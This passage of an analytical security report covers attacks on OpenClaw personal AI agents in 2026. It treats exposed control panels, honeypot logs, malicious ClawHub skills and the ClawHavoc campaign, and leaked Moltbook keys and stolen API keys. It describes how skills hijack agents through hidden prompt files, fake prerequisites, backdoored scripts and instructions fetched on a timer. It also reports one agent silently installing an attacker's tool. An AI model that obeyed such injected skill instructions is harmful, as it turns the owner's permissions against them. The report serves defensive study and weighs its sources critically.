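None of these alone lets a stranger get into a password-protected panel. An old version could be dangerous simply because it has no login, but a version number does not show whether it has one.

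Hunt.io's count of vulnerable panels has the same weakness, though most of the panels were probably out of date. About 91% still had Clawdbot or Moltbot in the title, and the first release under the name OpenClaw was the one that fixed the vulnerability.

SiliconANGLE reports that SecurityScorecard classed 63% of observed deployments as exploitable, but 12,812 is 45% of the 28,663 addresses, 32% of the 40,214 instances, and 55% of the 23,505 active panels. The 63% must be based on some other total or some other definition of exploitable.

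The closest figure to a count of hijacks in these scans is SecurityScorecard's 549 instances that "correlated with prior breach activity". SiliconANGLE took this to mean that some of the environments had already been compromised, which may be true, but the correlation does not show that anyone had compromised the agents themselves. A breach could have happened before the owner installed OpenClaw, or through another program on the server. Cloud companies also reassign IP addresses, so the breach might have involved a previous customer.

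### What the decoys recorded

Researchers can learn more about attackers from a honeypot, a decoy service that records who attacks it and how. A decoy has no real users, so almost everyone who connects is either scanning the internet or looking for a way in.

Fogel and Cohen placed a decoy Clawdbot gateway on the default port in January, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection. The more capable ones ignored the language model and sent requests straight to the gateway. One session checked that the gateway was real, listed its agents and conversations, and then asked for the configuration, which would have contained the keys on a real installation. Other visitors asked for an older version of the gateway's protocol, apparently looking for installations without the latest fixes.

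Fogel and Cohen concluded that the attackers had read OpenClaw's source code, and several requests do name functions that exist only there. But the claim that every request matched a real function is overstated, because the log also contains generic test messages and attempts to run commands in a format that the gateway does not support. Fogel and Cohen suspected that those attempts came from a tool built for a different program. The log lists only seven source addresses, one of which sent 67% of the traffic. Somebody was clearly interested in these agents by late January, but it may have been only a handful of people, some of whom may have been researchers.

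Later traffic on the default port looks much heavier. According to CyberDesserts, GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on March 31 and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so the figure does not show how many were looking for OpenClaw. Between March 10 and April 13, a contributor's sensor at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects attack reports from volunteers, recorded 52 queries for AI tools, including OpenClaw. The queries apparently all came from one source.

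The daily logs in James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) show even less activity. On May 24 the decoy recorded 42 events from eight addresses, with 33 of the events coming from one address. On June 9 it recorded ten events from ten addresses. All were generic, low-severity probes, and nobody tried a username or password on either day. The decoy imitates a dashboard's login page on ordinary web domains behind Cloudflare, so attackers scanning the internet for OpenClaw's default port would probably not find it. These two days of logs are therefore weak evidence that interest had faded.

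*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a larger experiment that ran for eight weeks between May and July. It used a server that imitates 14 AI services, including an OpenClaw gateway on its usual port. Hammouchi and Lenzini built the OpenClaw decoy to record attempts to exploit the gateway's trust in localhost, gain administrator rights, and make the agent fetch skill packages. The decoy returns prepared answers and never runs anything a visitor sends.

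The whole server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Hammouchi and Lenzini do not say how much of the traffic went to the OpenClaw decoy, so the experiment cannot show how often people attacked it. Three addresses sent 601 requests carrying a program that steals cloud credentials, all to the decoy for LiteLLM, which passes requests to different model companies. Hammouchi and Lenzini then searched every stored request for hidden code and found no other malicious program, so they found none sent to the OpenClaw decoy.

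That result makes it unlikely that anyone sent the OpenClaw decoy an encoded program of this sort, though the search could not detect every encoding. It doesn't show whether anyone tried easier attacks, such as asking for the configuration file or telling the agent in plain English to forward some email, because those require no code.

Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted fake credentials, but nobody used them. They attribute this mainly to the setup, since thieves can be detected using a planted key only after the key has reached the places where they look. They present the deployment as a test of the instrument and draw no conclusions about attackers in general from one server.

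Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days, from June to September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated discovery, but some visitors tried to run code or install cryptocurrency miners. Criminals attacking exposed AI services had no obvious reason to spare OpenClaw, but a comparably detailed record for OpenClaw would be stronger evidence than this analogy.

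### The claim of 30,000 compromised agents

Some news sites reported that hackers had taken over tens of thousands of agents. VPNCentral's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* reported over 30,000 "compromised setups" as confirmed and described them as spreading password-stealing malware through Telegram. If that were true, somebody would have been running something close to a botnet of personal agents in February.

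Cheek's original post reports "over 30,000 exposed instances". It also reports confirmed malicious activity, including the theft of API keys, but does not say how many of those instances were affected. According to Cheek, people were sharing the malware on Telegram. VPNCentral's article, which relies on Flare's research, instead describes the exposed agents as victims that then distributed the malware.

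Most of the specific evidence in Cheek's post concerns malicious skills and fake installation instructions, which can reach an agent whether or not its panel is on the internet. The post lists possible weaknesses in exposed panels and refers to other researchers' decoys, but it doesn't describe any agent that was hijacked through an exposed panel. It also associates CVE-2026-25253, the leaking link flaw, with an unrelated campaign of malicious skills.

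Çelebi (2026) made the same mistake with SecurityScorecard's research, writing on the technology site Dataconomy in April that hackers were "compromising more than 28,000 systems worldwide". SecurityScorecard had counted 28,663 addresses with a reachable panel, not compromised systems. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, says that researchers confirmed system takeovers in multiple countries, but it doesn't give a number. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

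### Confirmed hijacks

The best-documented case of someone entering other people's agents through open panels is still O'Reilly's research in January. The decoys recorded attempts by others, but they had no real agents behind them. Claw Times presents a February 22 post on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data, as an example of what a compromised agent can lead to. A seller's post is a reason to investigate but does not by itself confirm a break-in.

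None of the scanning firms published a count of agents that criminals had hijacked through an exposed panel. The true number is very unlikely to be zero, because hundreds of gateways apparently had no login in January, their addresses were easy to find, and at least one visitor to Fogel and Cohen's decoy knew which request would return the keys. But multiplying the number of exposed panels by a guessed attack rate would produce another unsupported figure.

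The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of safety for personal agents than it would be for a bank. A scanning firm can tell that a panel responds, but logging in to look for an intruder would normally be illegal. The victim is often one person with a rented server, who may attribute a strange bill to the agent's normal token use and never report it.

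## Malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace

A malicious skill can reach an agent that outsiders cannot connect to, because the owner installs the skill. A laptop behind a home router, with a long random token on its gateway, is no safer from malicious skills than a rented server with an open control panel. Attackers began publishing these skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, in the last week of January 2026. By February 5, researchers had counted more than a thousand.

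*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's use of a skill into three stages. The agent reads only the skill's short description when a session starts, loads the written instructions when a request matches that description, and then runs any code the instructions call for. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) points out that the agent does all this with its own privileges. A malicious skill looks much like any other because skills are supposed to contain instructions, whereas a prompt injection in an email works only if the model wrongly treats the email's text as instructions.

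According to Snyk (2026), a security firm that audited the marketplace, a skill inherits all of the agent's permissions. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill can therefore act in the owner's accounts without stealing a password.

Publishing a skill took one text file and a GitHub account at least a week old. According to Snyk, ClawHub did not review skills or require publishers to sign their code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the marketplace did not tie publishers to a verified identity, so an attacker needed only the time to prepare a package for each attempt. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software packages, reports in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) that it found the first malicious skill within minutes. Many of the malicious skills displayed the harmful command openly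 in their first paragraph.

### Instructions that persuade the owner

Most of the malicious skills found in early 2026 contained no malware. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one that offered stock data from Yahoo Finance. VirusTotal runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, and none flagged this skill, which contained almost no code.

The malware came from a "prerequisite" that the owner supposedly had to install first. On Windows, the owner had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside. The password kept automatic scanners from inspecting the archive. On a Mac, the owner had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into the Terminal. The command downloaded and ran a file from the attacker's server, but it was encoded, so a reader could not easily see this.

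The Mac file was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026). It steals saved passwords, browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and SSH keys that give access to other computers.

When the owner pastes the command, the skill has deceived the owner without hijacking the agent, and the same trick would work in the installation notes for a video editor. But an agent can also read the instructions and carry them out itself. Trend Micro studied 39 skills that required a fake command-line tool. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its model, the agent recognized the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, it either installed the tool silently or kept asking the owner to install it. An agent that installs the tool has obeyed an outsider's order, so it has been hijacked.

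The thief still needed the owner's help, so the program showed a fake window asking for the Mac's password and then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that some OpenClaw owners may already have given that permission.

Trend Micro's two samples collected documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. They did not take .env files, where many owners keep their model keys, and OpenClaw normally stores its credentials elsewhere in the home directory. These samples may therefore have stolen the owner's data but missed the agent's own keys. Other versions may have taken more. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, found that the samples differed mainly in which file types they stole, and Koi reported that the Windows program could record keystrokes.

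### Code that the skill runs

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill for checking odds on the prediction site Polymarket that ran an attacker's code without the owner's help. The skill had more than 460 lines of well-structured code and fetched real market data, but one line in the middle contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever it sent back.

Koi reported that this happened during an ordinary market search. VirusTotal found that the program also ran the same search as a supposed warm-up before reading the user's command. The backdoor therefore worked even if the agent only opened the script to see its help text.

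The server replied with an instruction to open a reverse shell, an outgoing connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. Home routers do not normally block outgoing connections, and this one could stay open after the agent had finished the task. The agent's transcript would probably show only a request for market odds.

A skill called rankaj fetched the weather as advertised, but it also read the agent's file of keys and sent the contents to a web address along with the weather data. This was a less severe hijack than the Polymarket backdoor because it gave the publisher the agent's secrets but no control over the machine. VirusTotal found another weather skill whose suggested test command also added the publisher's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine. The added key lets the publisher in only if a remote login service is running and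 reachable, which is often not the case inside a container.

### Text that redirects the agent

A skill can also take over an agent with plain-language instructions. VirusTotal's example, a skill called wake-up, invited agents into a "collective consciousness" and told them to recruit other agents, while its server kept a tally of "infections". The skill also added a checklist for the agent's timer, so that every four hours the agent would contact the publisher's website, upload material and collect new instructions.

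VirusTotal thought the content was probably an art project or a social experiment. The mechanism would work equally well for a criminal, because the publisher can change the instructions on the website without touching the skill that owners have already installed. Reviewing the skill therefore cannot show what it will fetch later. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content that could control the agent at the time of use, compared with 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

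Another skill, devinism, was openly described in its own text as the first AI religion and a harmless virus of ideas. Its installer wrote "reminders" into the agent's persona file and operating rules, and deleting the skill's folder may leave those lines behind. Somebody had to run the installer, so the attack relied on persuading the owner as well as changing the agent. Unit 42 later reported skills that used text to make money by steering an agent's financial advice or having agents pool cryptocurrency.

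Sources differ on how common prompt injection is in malicious skills, mostly because they label it differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sites and found it nearly absent, with 86.3% relying on a fake prerequisite. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose, and a sample of its scanner's output labels an encoded command in a fake prerequisite "prompt injection". Guo and colleagues put most fake prerequisites in a separate category, although they also use one to illustrate prompt injection. Skills that changed an agent's identity or instructions, instead of delivering malware, were rare in their collection.

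### A harmless test in January

The first well-documented malicious skill was an experiment. O'Reilly, who had just found the open control panels, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which promised to help people think like Elon Musk. MITRE dates the case to January 26. Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* reproduces MITRE's record of how it worked:

1. O'Reilly put the harmful prompt in a second file, which the agent reads when someone uses the skill. The marketplace page did not display every file, so a careful visitor could miss it.
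2. He used a script to raise the skill's download count.
3. A user installed the skill and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, what Elon would do.
4. Claude Code read the hidden prompt and prepared a command that contacted O'Reilly's server.
5. It asked the user for permission. O'Reilly had chosen a web address that resembled the marketplace's own, and the user clicked confirm.

The command only contacted the server and displayed a warning. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the message told users they had been harmlessly hacked. A real attacker could have run anything at that point.

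In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*, O'Reilly blames the last step on habit, comparing permission prompts to cookie banners, which people click away without reading. He expects agents to make the problem worse, because an agent following a malicious skill will politely and plausibly explain to its owner why the dangerous step is necessary. With the default settings given in OpenClaw's documentation, no prompt would have appeared.

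The faked popularity matters as much as the hidden prompt. ClawHub did not limit how often one person could add to a download count, so O'Reilly used a script to push his above 4,000, which took the skill to the top of the chart. MITRE's short summary mentions "4,000+ downloads within a single hour", which wrongly suggests that thousands of people trusted the skill. By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries ran it in eight hours.

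After one script was fixed, the security firm Silverfort found that anyone could still raise the download counter without logging in, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*. Silverfort pushed its test skill to first place in its category, and people outside the firm installed and ran it.

### ClawHavoc, from January 27 to February 5

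Criminals began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub a day after O'Reilly's test. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 published from January 27 to 29, most of them posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. Their documentation was 500 to 700 lines long, which made them look professional, and it repeated a warning that the owner had to install an "AuthTool" first. The first version of OpenSourceMalware's story gave the number as only 14, as does Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub*.

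A much larger wave followed from January 31 to February 2. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 skills, 354 of them from one account. That account repeatedly uploaded the same skills with a few random characters added to the names, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater". Both waves used the same server. The count of 386 probably includes some skills from the first wave, because OpenSourceMalware's breakdown by account lists publishers whose skills date from January 27 to 29.

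On February 1, Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The researcher Oren Yomtov did the work with his own OpenClaw agent and validated each finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills and assigned 335 to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Cryptocurrency tools were the largest group, with 111 skills. Others offered YouTube utilities or Google Workspace connections, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

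Removing the skills was slow at first. OpenSourceMalware had contacted Steinberger and the marketplace's administrators several times, and complained that most of the skills were still online when Steinberger replied. By February 3, the project reported that it had removed the known ones by hand. It also added a button for reporting skills and hid any skill that three users had reported, but the attackers uploaded more. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) records that ClawHub removed one fake marketplace tool on February 3, and that a renamed copy was working later the same day.

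On February 5, Antiy CERT reported 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Most were already gone from ClawHub, but 60 packages from one account were still available.

### Why the counts of one campaign differ

The count grew from 341 to 1,184 partly because the attackers kept uploading. VirusTotal had analyzed 314 skills from the most active account by February 2, OpenSourceMalware listed 354 a day later, and Antiy CERT attributed 677 to that account. A second account has 390 packages in Antiy CERT's table but does not appear in OpenSourceMalware's. Together, the two accounts published 90% of the packages Antiy CERT counted.

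The researchers also counted different sets of packages. Koi examined what ClawHub offered at the time of its audit, while Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository, which still held deleted packages. This probably explains why Koi's updated February 16 count of 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700 was lower than the count Antiy CERT had published eleven days earlier.

Koi and Antiy CERT also drew the campaign's boundaries differently. Koi left six skills out of ClawHavoc: the Polymarket backdoor and a twin, the weather skill that stole keys, and three "AuthTool" skills from the first wave. Antiy CERT's total includes all the accounts that published them. Koi's decision to exclude the "AuthTool" skills is debatable because their Mac command contacted the same server as the rest of the campaign.

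The figure of 1,184 is a count of known malicious packages in ClawHub's history, not of separate attacks, and most of the packages were near-identical copies. Nobody has shown that one group controlled all 12 accounts, and Antiy CERT wrote that the relationships between the publishers needed more analysis.

### How much of ClawHub was malicious

Estimates of the share of skills that were malicious in the first week of February range from about 2% to 17%. The low estimate comes from Snyk, which scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum. The scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills and some kind of flaw in 1,467. Many of these flaws came from carelessness, such as a developer leaving their own key in the text. In its headline, Snyk nevertheless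 calls the 1,467 "malicious payloads", which is wrong by its own definitions.

Snyk's scanner also flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, which is closer to the 12% that Koi classed as malicious. A fake prerequisite would be likely to trigger a download warning, so both firms probably flagged many of the same skills.

Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* (2026) gives the high estimate, reporting that around 17% of the skills it analyzed showed malicious behavior. The figure is plausible for a week in which two accounts were uploading hundreds of copies, but it is hard to check because Bitdefender doesn't report how many skills it analyzed or what test it applied.

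Two academic audits found smaller shares. *ClawdPwned* checked 2,556 skills against a standard list of risks in language-model software and classified 49 as likely malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analyzed a much larger catalogue from April 20. Its software flagged 2,473 candidates, and its researchers confirmed 627 after running the skills and reviewing the evidence by hand.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
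|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills, each validated by a researcher | 341 (12%) |
| Snyk, February 5 | 3,984 skills | Malicious payloads confirmed by hand, with the review incomplete | 76 (2%) |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | ClawHub's historical repository | Malicious packages, including deleted ones | 1,184 |
| Bitdefender, first week of February | Number not given | Skills with "malicious behavior" | about 17% |
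| Koi, February 16 | More than 10,700 skills | Malicious skills | 824 (about 8%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills | Skills "likely malicious" | 49 (2%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April 20 | 66,157 skills | Malicious skills confirmed after testing and review | 627 (1%) |

The share of malicious skills fell from 12% to 1% mainly because ClawHub grew. It listed 23 times as many skills in April as on February 1, while the number of confirmed malicious ones less than doubled. By April, ClawHub was also scanning new submissions.

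These percentages measure the share of skills that are malicious, not an owner's chance of installing one. An attacker who uploads 28 copies of one skill raises the percentage, but the same people would be choosing among the copies. A single malicious skill at the top of the marketplace's rankings could do more harm than all 28.

### Comments under honest skills

In February, attackers used ClawHub without publishing a skill, by posting comments under some of the most downloaded legitimate skills, such as those for Trello and Slack. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* describes a comment, disguised as a fix for a common problem, with instructions to run an encoded command. The command installed Atomic Stealer from the same server that ClawHavoc had used. PolySwarm, a malware analysis company, also linked the comments to ClawHavoc's infrastructure.

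ClawHub had recently started scanning skill packages, but the scanner did not check comments. The usual advice to stick to popular skills did not help either, because the skills themselves were not malicious. The comments were meant to trick owners into running a command. None of the reports describes an agent that read a comment and ran the command on its own.

### What is known of the victims

No published investigation gives the number of people infected by malicious skills. The available figures are download counts: nearly 7,000 for the most active ClawHavoc account, 7,743 for the fake marketplace tool that Snyk found, and 14,285 for the 60 packages that Antiy CERT found still online.

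Those numbers could be far too high. O'Reilly had shown how easily a publisher could fake them, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* lists inflated downloads and ratings among ClawHavoc's methods. Security firms that copied the whole catalogue to audit it presumably added to the counts too. Downloading a skill with a fake prerequisite also infected nobody until the owner or the agent installed the extra program. On a Mac, the owner then had to ignore the system's warnings and type in a password. The Polymarket backdoor required none of these steps, so downloading it was much more likely to cause an infection.

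Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHavoc led to 247,000 confirmed installations and the theft of $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but does not explain where these figures come from. Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware, which investigated the campaign first, reported any confirmed installations or a sum stolen, and researchers at the time recorded tens of thousands of downloads at most. Tencent's figures are not reliable enough to use without supporting evidence.

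ClawHavoc very probably had some victims. Unit 42 found that its server was still receiving traffic from new malicious skills more than three months after Koi's report. Criminals who rent their malware by the month are unlikely to continue for that long without earning anything.

The attackers' operation looks more like theft than a botnet. Trend Micro's samples collected the files, uploaded them and installed nothing to keep themselves running. Unit 42 describes some "auto-updater" skills that also created a scheduled job, which kept the machine in contact with the attackers' server after the owner had deleted the skill. The attackers could have used that connection to send commands later, but Unit 42 does not report that they did.

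## Stolen API keys and account tokens

Most secrets copied from an agent work from anywhere, so a thief no longer needs access to the machine. They keep working after the owner closes the control panel or deletes the malicious skill that leaked them. Some only let a thief spend the owner's money or use the owner's accounts, but the gateway's own token can give a thief control of the agent.

### What a thief can do with each secret

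As of September 2026, OpenClaw stored model keys in one database and OAuth tokens for some connected services in another, according to its *Secrets, storage, and logs*. A service such as Google issues OAuth tokens so that a program can use someone's account without knowing the password. The service often issues an access token that soon expires and a refresh token that the program can exchange for new access tokens. A thief with the refresh token can keep reading a mailbox or calendar until someone cancels the token, but only within the permissions the owner granted.

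A thief with a stolen model key appears to the model company as another user on the owner's account, but cannot use the key to command the agent.

A bot token for Telegram, Discord or Slack is the agent's login to the messaging service. Someone who steals it can write to the owner as the agent, and may be able to collect messages meant for the agent. The thief normally can't give the agent orders, because the gateway checks who sent each message and the token identifies the thief as the bot, not the owner. A stolen WhatsApp login can be worse, because if the owner has connected the agent to their personal number, the gateway may accept the thief's messages as the owner's.

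The gateway token gives its holder the owner's rights over the agent, but a thief also needs a way to reach the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a stolen token works remotely if the gateway's port is exposed. The malicious link that depthfirst demonstrated avoided the need for an exposed port by using the owner's browser. The gateway also recognizes approved devices, which each use a private key to prove their identity. A thief with both the token and an approved device's key could probably connect without requesting a new approval.

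| Secret | What a thief can do | Can the thief command the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Run models at the owner's expense | No |
| Telegram, Discord or Slack bot token | Write as the agent, perhaps read messages sent to it | Not normally |
| WhatsApp or Signal login | Read and send messages from that account | Only if the gateway treats the account as the owner's |
| OAuth token | Use an email, calendar or other account within its permissions | No |
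| Gateway token or password | Do whatever the owner can do through the control panel | Yes, if the thief can reach the gateway |
| Approved device's private key | Pose as the owner's phone or computer | Probably, together with the gateway token |

### Configuration files and open folders

The control panels that were open to outsiders in January leaked several of these secrets at once. SOCRadar's *What Is Clawdbot and Is It Actually Safe to Run* (2026) adds that the exposed conversations could go back months, and that an outsider who was also able to give commands could change the replies the owner saw.

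Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) describes a leak that a login on the panel would not have stopped. Between January 26 and 28, the scanning firm searched for web servers that listed their files to visitors, and found several with files from agent installations. Some of those files contained identity keys or pairing codes for Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp, which could let a visitor impersonate the agent. Modat does not give an exact number of servers or report that anyone had used the keys.

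According to GitLab, OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.7 also exposed the agent's gateway token by putting it in the control panel's web address, which the panel used to save the token in the browser's storage. Someone could therefore find a working administrator token in the browser without access to the agent's folder.

### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that became famous in late January 2026. Each registered agent has a Moltbook API key that lets it post and send messages. On January 31, O'Reilly discovered that these keys were in a database anyone could read. The AI Times' *Moltbook Database Exposed* (2026) reports that he spent several hours trying to reach Moltbook before posting a warning on Twitter. The cloud security firm Wiz independently found the same fault.

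Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the fault to missing access rules on the site's database. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting company. A site built this way can send every visitor's browser a key that identifies the database. The key is safe to publish as long as the site has row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook did not have those rules. Wiz's researchers found the key in the site's code within minutes, used it to request the agents' records, and got administrator-level access. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

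The database held about 4.75 million records, including:

- API keys for 1.5 million registered agents, with the codes for claiming ownership of them
- personal details of about 17,000 owners
- 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a planned developer product
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI API keys in plain text

Wiz gives a total of 35,000 exposed email addresses, so many of the owners presumably had no address on file.

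The AI Times gives the number of agents as 1.4 million and Wiz as 1.5 million, but both figures count registrations. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register, and Wiz found an average of 88 per owner. Moltbook also could not tell whether an "agent" was a program using a language model or a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the site was largely "humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) repeated. The number of owners, 17,000, is a better guide to how many people the leak affected, though it does not show how many of them ran OpenClaw.

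The "1.5 million API keys" were keys to Moltbook accounts, and a thief could not use them to run a language model. The OpenAI keys in the private messages could cost their owners money, but Wiz does not say how many there were.

An outsider with an agent's Moltbook key could post, send messages and otherwise act as that agent on the site. Gizmodo and 404 Media described this as taking control of the agents, which is accurate for their Moltbook accounts, but the keys did not give access to the gateways on the owners' machines. Outsiders could also edit existing posts through the database without any agent's key. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of a real post. An attacker could have used the same access to plant prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents would read.

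Moltbook closed the database in stages over a little more than three hours. Wiz contacted its maintainer at 21:48 UTC on January 31 and sent the details 18 minutes later. Moltbook had secured the tables with the agents' keys and owners' details by 23:29, and the private messages by 00:13. Wiz then found that anyone could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. At 01:00, Moltbook secured the last tables, which Wiz had only just discovered.

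Closing the database did not cancel any keys that someone had already copied. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised owners to change their agent's key "if that feature becomes available", which suggests they could not yet do so. Wiz does not say how long the database had been open, whether anyone else had copied it, or whether Moltbook later replaced the keys.

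### Skills that expose secrets by accident

A few days later, Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reported that 283 of the 3,984 ClawHub skills scanned (7.1%) leaked secrets, although their developers meant no harm.

Many of these skills tell the model to write the key into a command or a reply, although an ordinary program can use a key without displaying it. The key becomes part of the conversation, so the agent sends it to the model provider and keeps it in the transcript. Anyone who later reads the transcript, or tricks the agent into repeating the key, can get it.

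One skill gave the agent an email address and told it to save the inbox key in memory, then send the owner a link containing that key. Another, for buying products from Amazon, had the agent ask for the owner's card number and security code, put them into a shell command and, with permission, save the card details for next time. The skill assured the owner that the shopping service would never receive the card details, but the model company did. A third exported old conversations without removing any secrets, so a key exposed by one skill could end up in a document that the owner shared.

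The 283 skills contain unsafe instructions, but Snyk does not report how many secrets they leaked in practice. Snyk explains that these skills are not malware, then confusingly calls them "malicious agent skills" in its closing advice. OpenClaw's September documentation says the program always redacts logs and transcripts, but still warns that transcripts can contain secrets that someone pasted into a conversation.

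### Infostealers take the whole folder

In February, the security firm Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had copied an owner's OpenClaw files, including the gateway token, the device's private key, the persona file and the memory files. The token was long and random, which made it hard to guess but didn't stop the malware from copying it.

Hudson Rock describes one victim and does not say that the thief used the token or the device key. The memory files would be useful even to a thief who could not reach the gateway. They probably contained daily notes on the owner's activities, private messages and calendar, which could help someone write a convincing scam.

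Hudson Rock says the malware had no component built for OpenClaw and captured the files inadvertently during a broad search for sensitive material. But it also gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the malware searched for. If the malware looked for that name, somebody had added it deliberately. Hudson Rock expected infostealer developers to build dedicated tools for agent files, as they already do for Chrome and Telegram.

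Thieves wanted agents' keys by then, though some accounts exaggerate how much. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* calls the agent's plain-text key file the main target of ClawHavoc, the campaign of malicious ClawHub skills. Trend Micro's samples from that campaign did not collect such files, and Koi treated the weather skill that stole them as separate from the campaign.

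Keeping every key in one readable file made theft easy, as Auth0 points out. OpenClaw has since moved the model keys into a database, but this probably does little to stop an infostealer, because malware running under the owner's account can usually read whatever the agent can read. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the keys on a stolen laptop but not on a computer that is switched on and infected.

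### How criminals use stolen model keys

Security firms call the theft of paid model access LLMjacking. In one case, according to Techzine, someone used the Google Cloud key of a three-developer startup in Mexico to make $82,314 worth of requests on February 11 and 12, 2026, mostly to two Gemini models. The startup normally spent about $180 a month. The figures come from a developer's post on Reddit. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the team had asked Google for relief but said it had not received an adjustment.

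The charges can build up before anyone can react. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small prototype reported losing about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes on April 28. Nobody had used the project since November. Google's automated systems suspended it shortly after the spike.

A thief can also sell the access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how one such business worked. Cohen and Fogel, of Pillar Security, also set up the decoy Clawdbot gateway in January, but this investigation used decoys of other AI services. Bots first searched the internet for model servers that anyone could use. Within about two to eight hours, other machines tested those servers to see which models were available and how good their answers were. A marketplace then advertised access to more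 than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January. Most of the weaknesses Cohen and Fogel list involve servers with no login, so the case is better evidence of a market for stolen access than of one for stolen keys.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) provided evidence about stolen keys and other credentials, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that some victims were charged over $100,000 in a single day, and that they included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, some lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. Google believes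 that Jet Night, a service selling unlimited model use for about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys.

Criminals also use the keys for their own attacks. Bitsight found that an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums used stolen keys, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). A botnet called Carbonato searched for model keys too.

None of these cases has been traced to a personal agent. A thief could use an agent's model key just as easily, but its owner would probably lose less than a large company would, especially if the account had a small prepaid balance or a firm spending limit.

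### Recovering after a theft

Changing the gateway password does not cancel the model key, the mailbox token or the messaging logins, because other companies issued those. It may not lock the thief out of the gateway either. GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026), published in April, describes a flaw that affected owners who kept the gateway token in separate secret storage. After they replaced the token, a running gateway could keep accepting the old one until they restarted it. In *OpenClaw Security Hardening*, digitalknk warns that paired devices and messaging connections may keep their access longer than the owner expects. If malware is still on the machine, it can steal the new password.

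OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends that the owner first contain the problem by stopping the gateway, closing any public access to it and blocking messages from risky senders. Stopping the gateway does not stop malware that runs separately, so an owner who suspects malware should disconnect the whole machine. On a rented server, they can do this with the hosting company's firewall. They should also copy the logs before restarting anything, because by default OpenClaw keeps them in a temporary folder that many systems clear.

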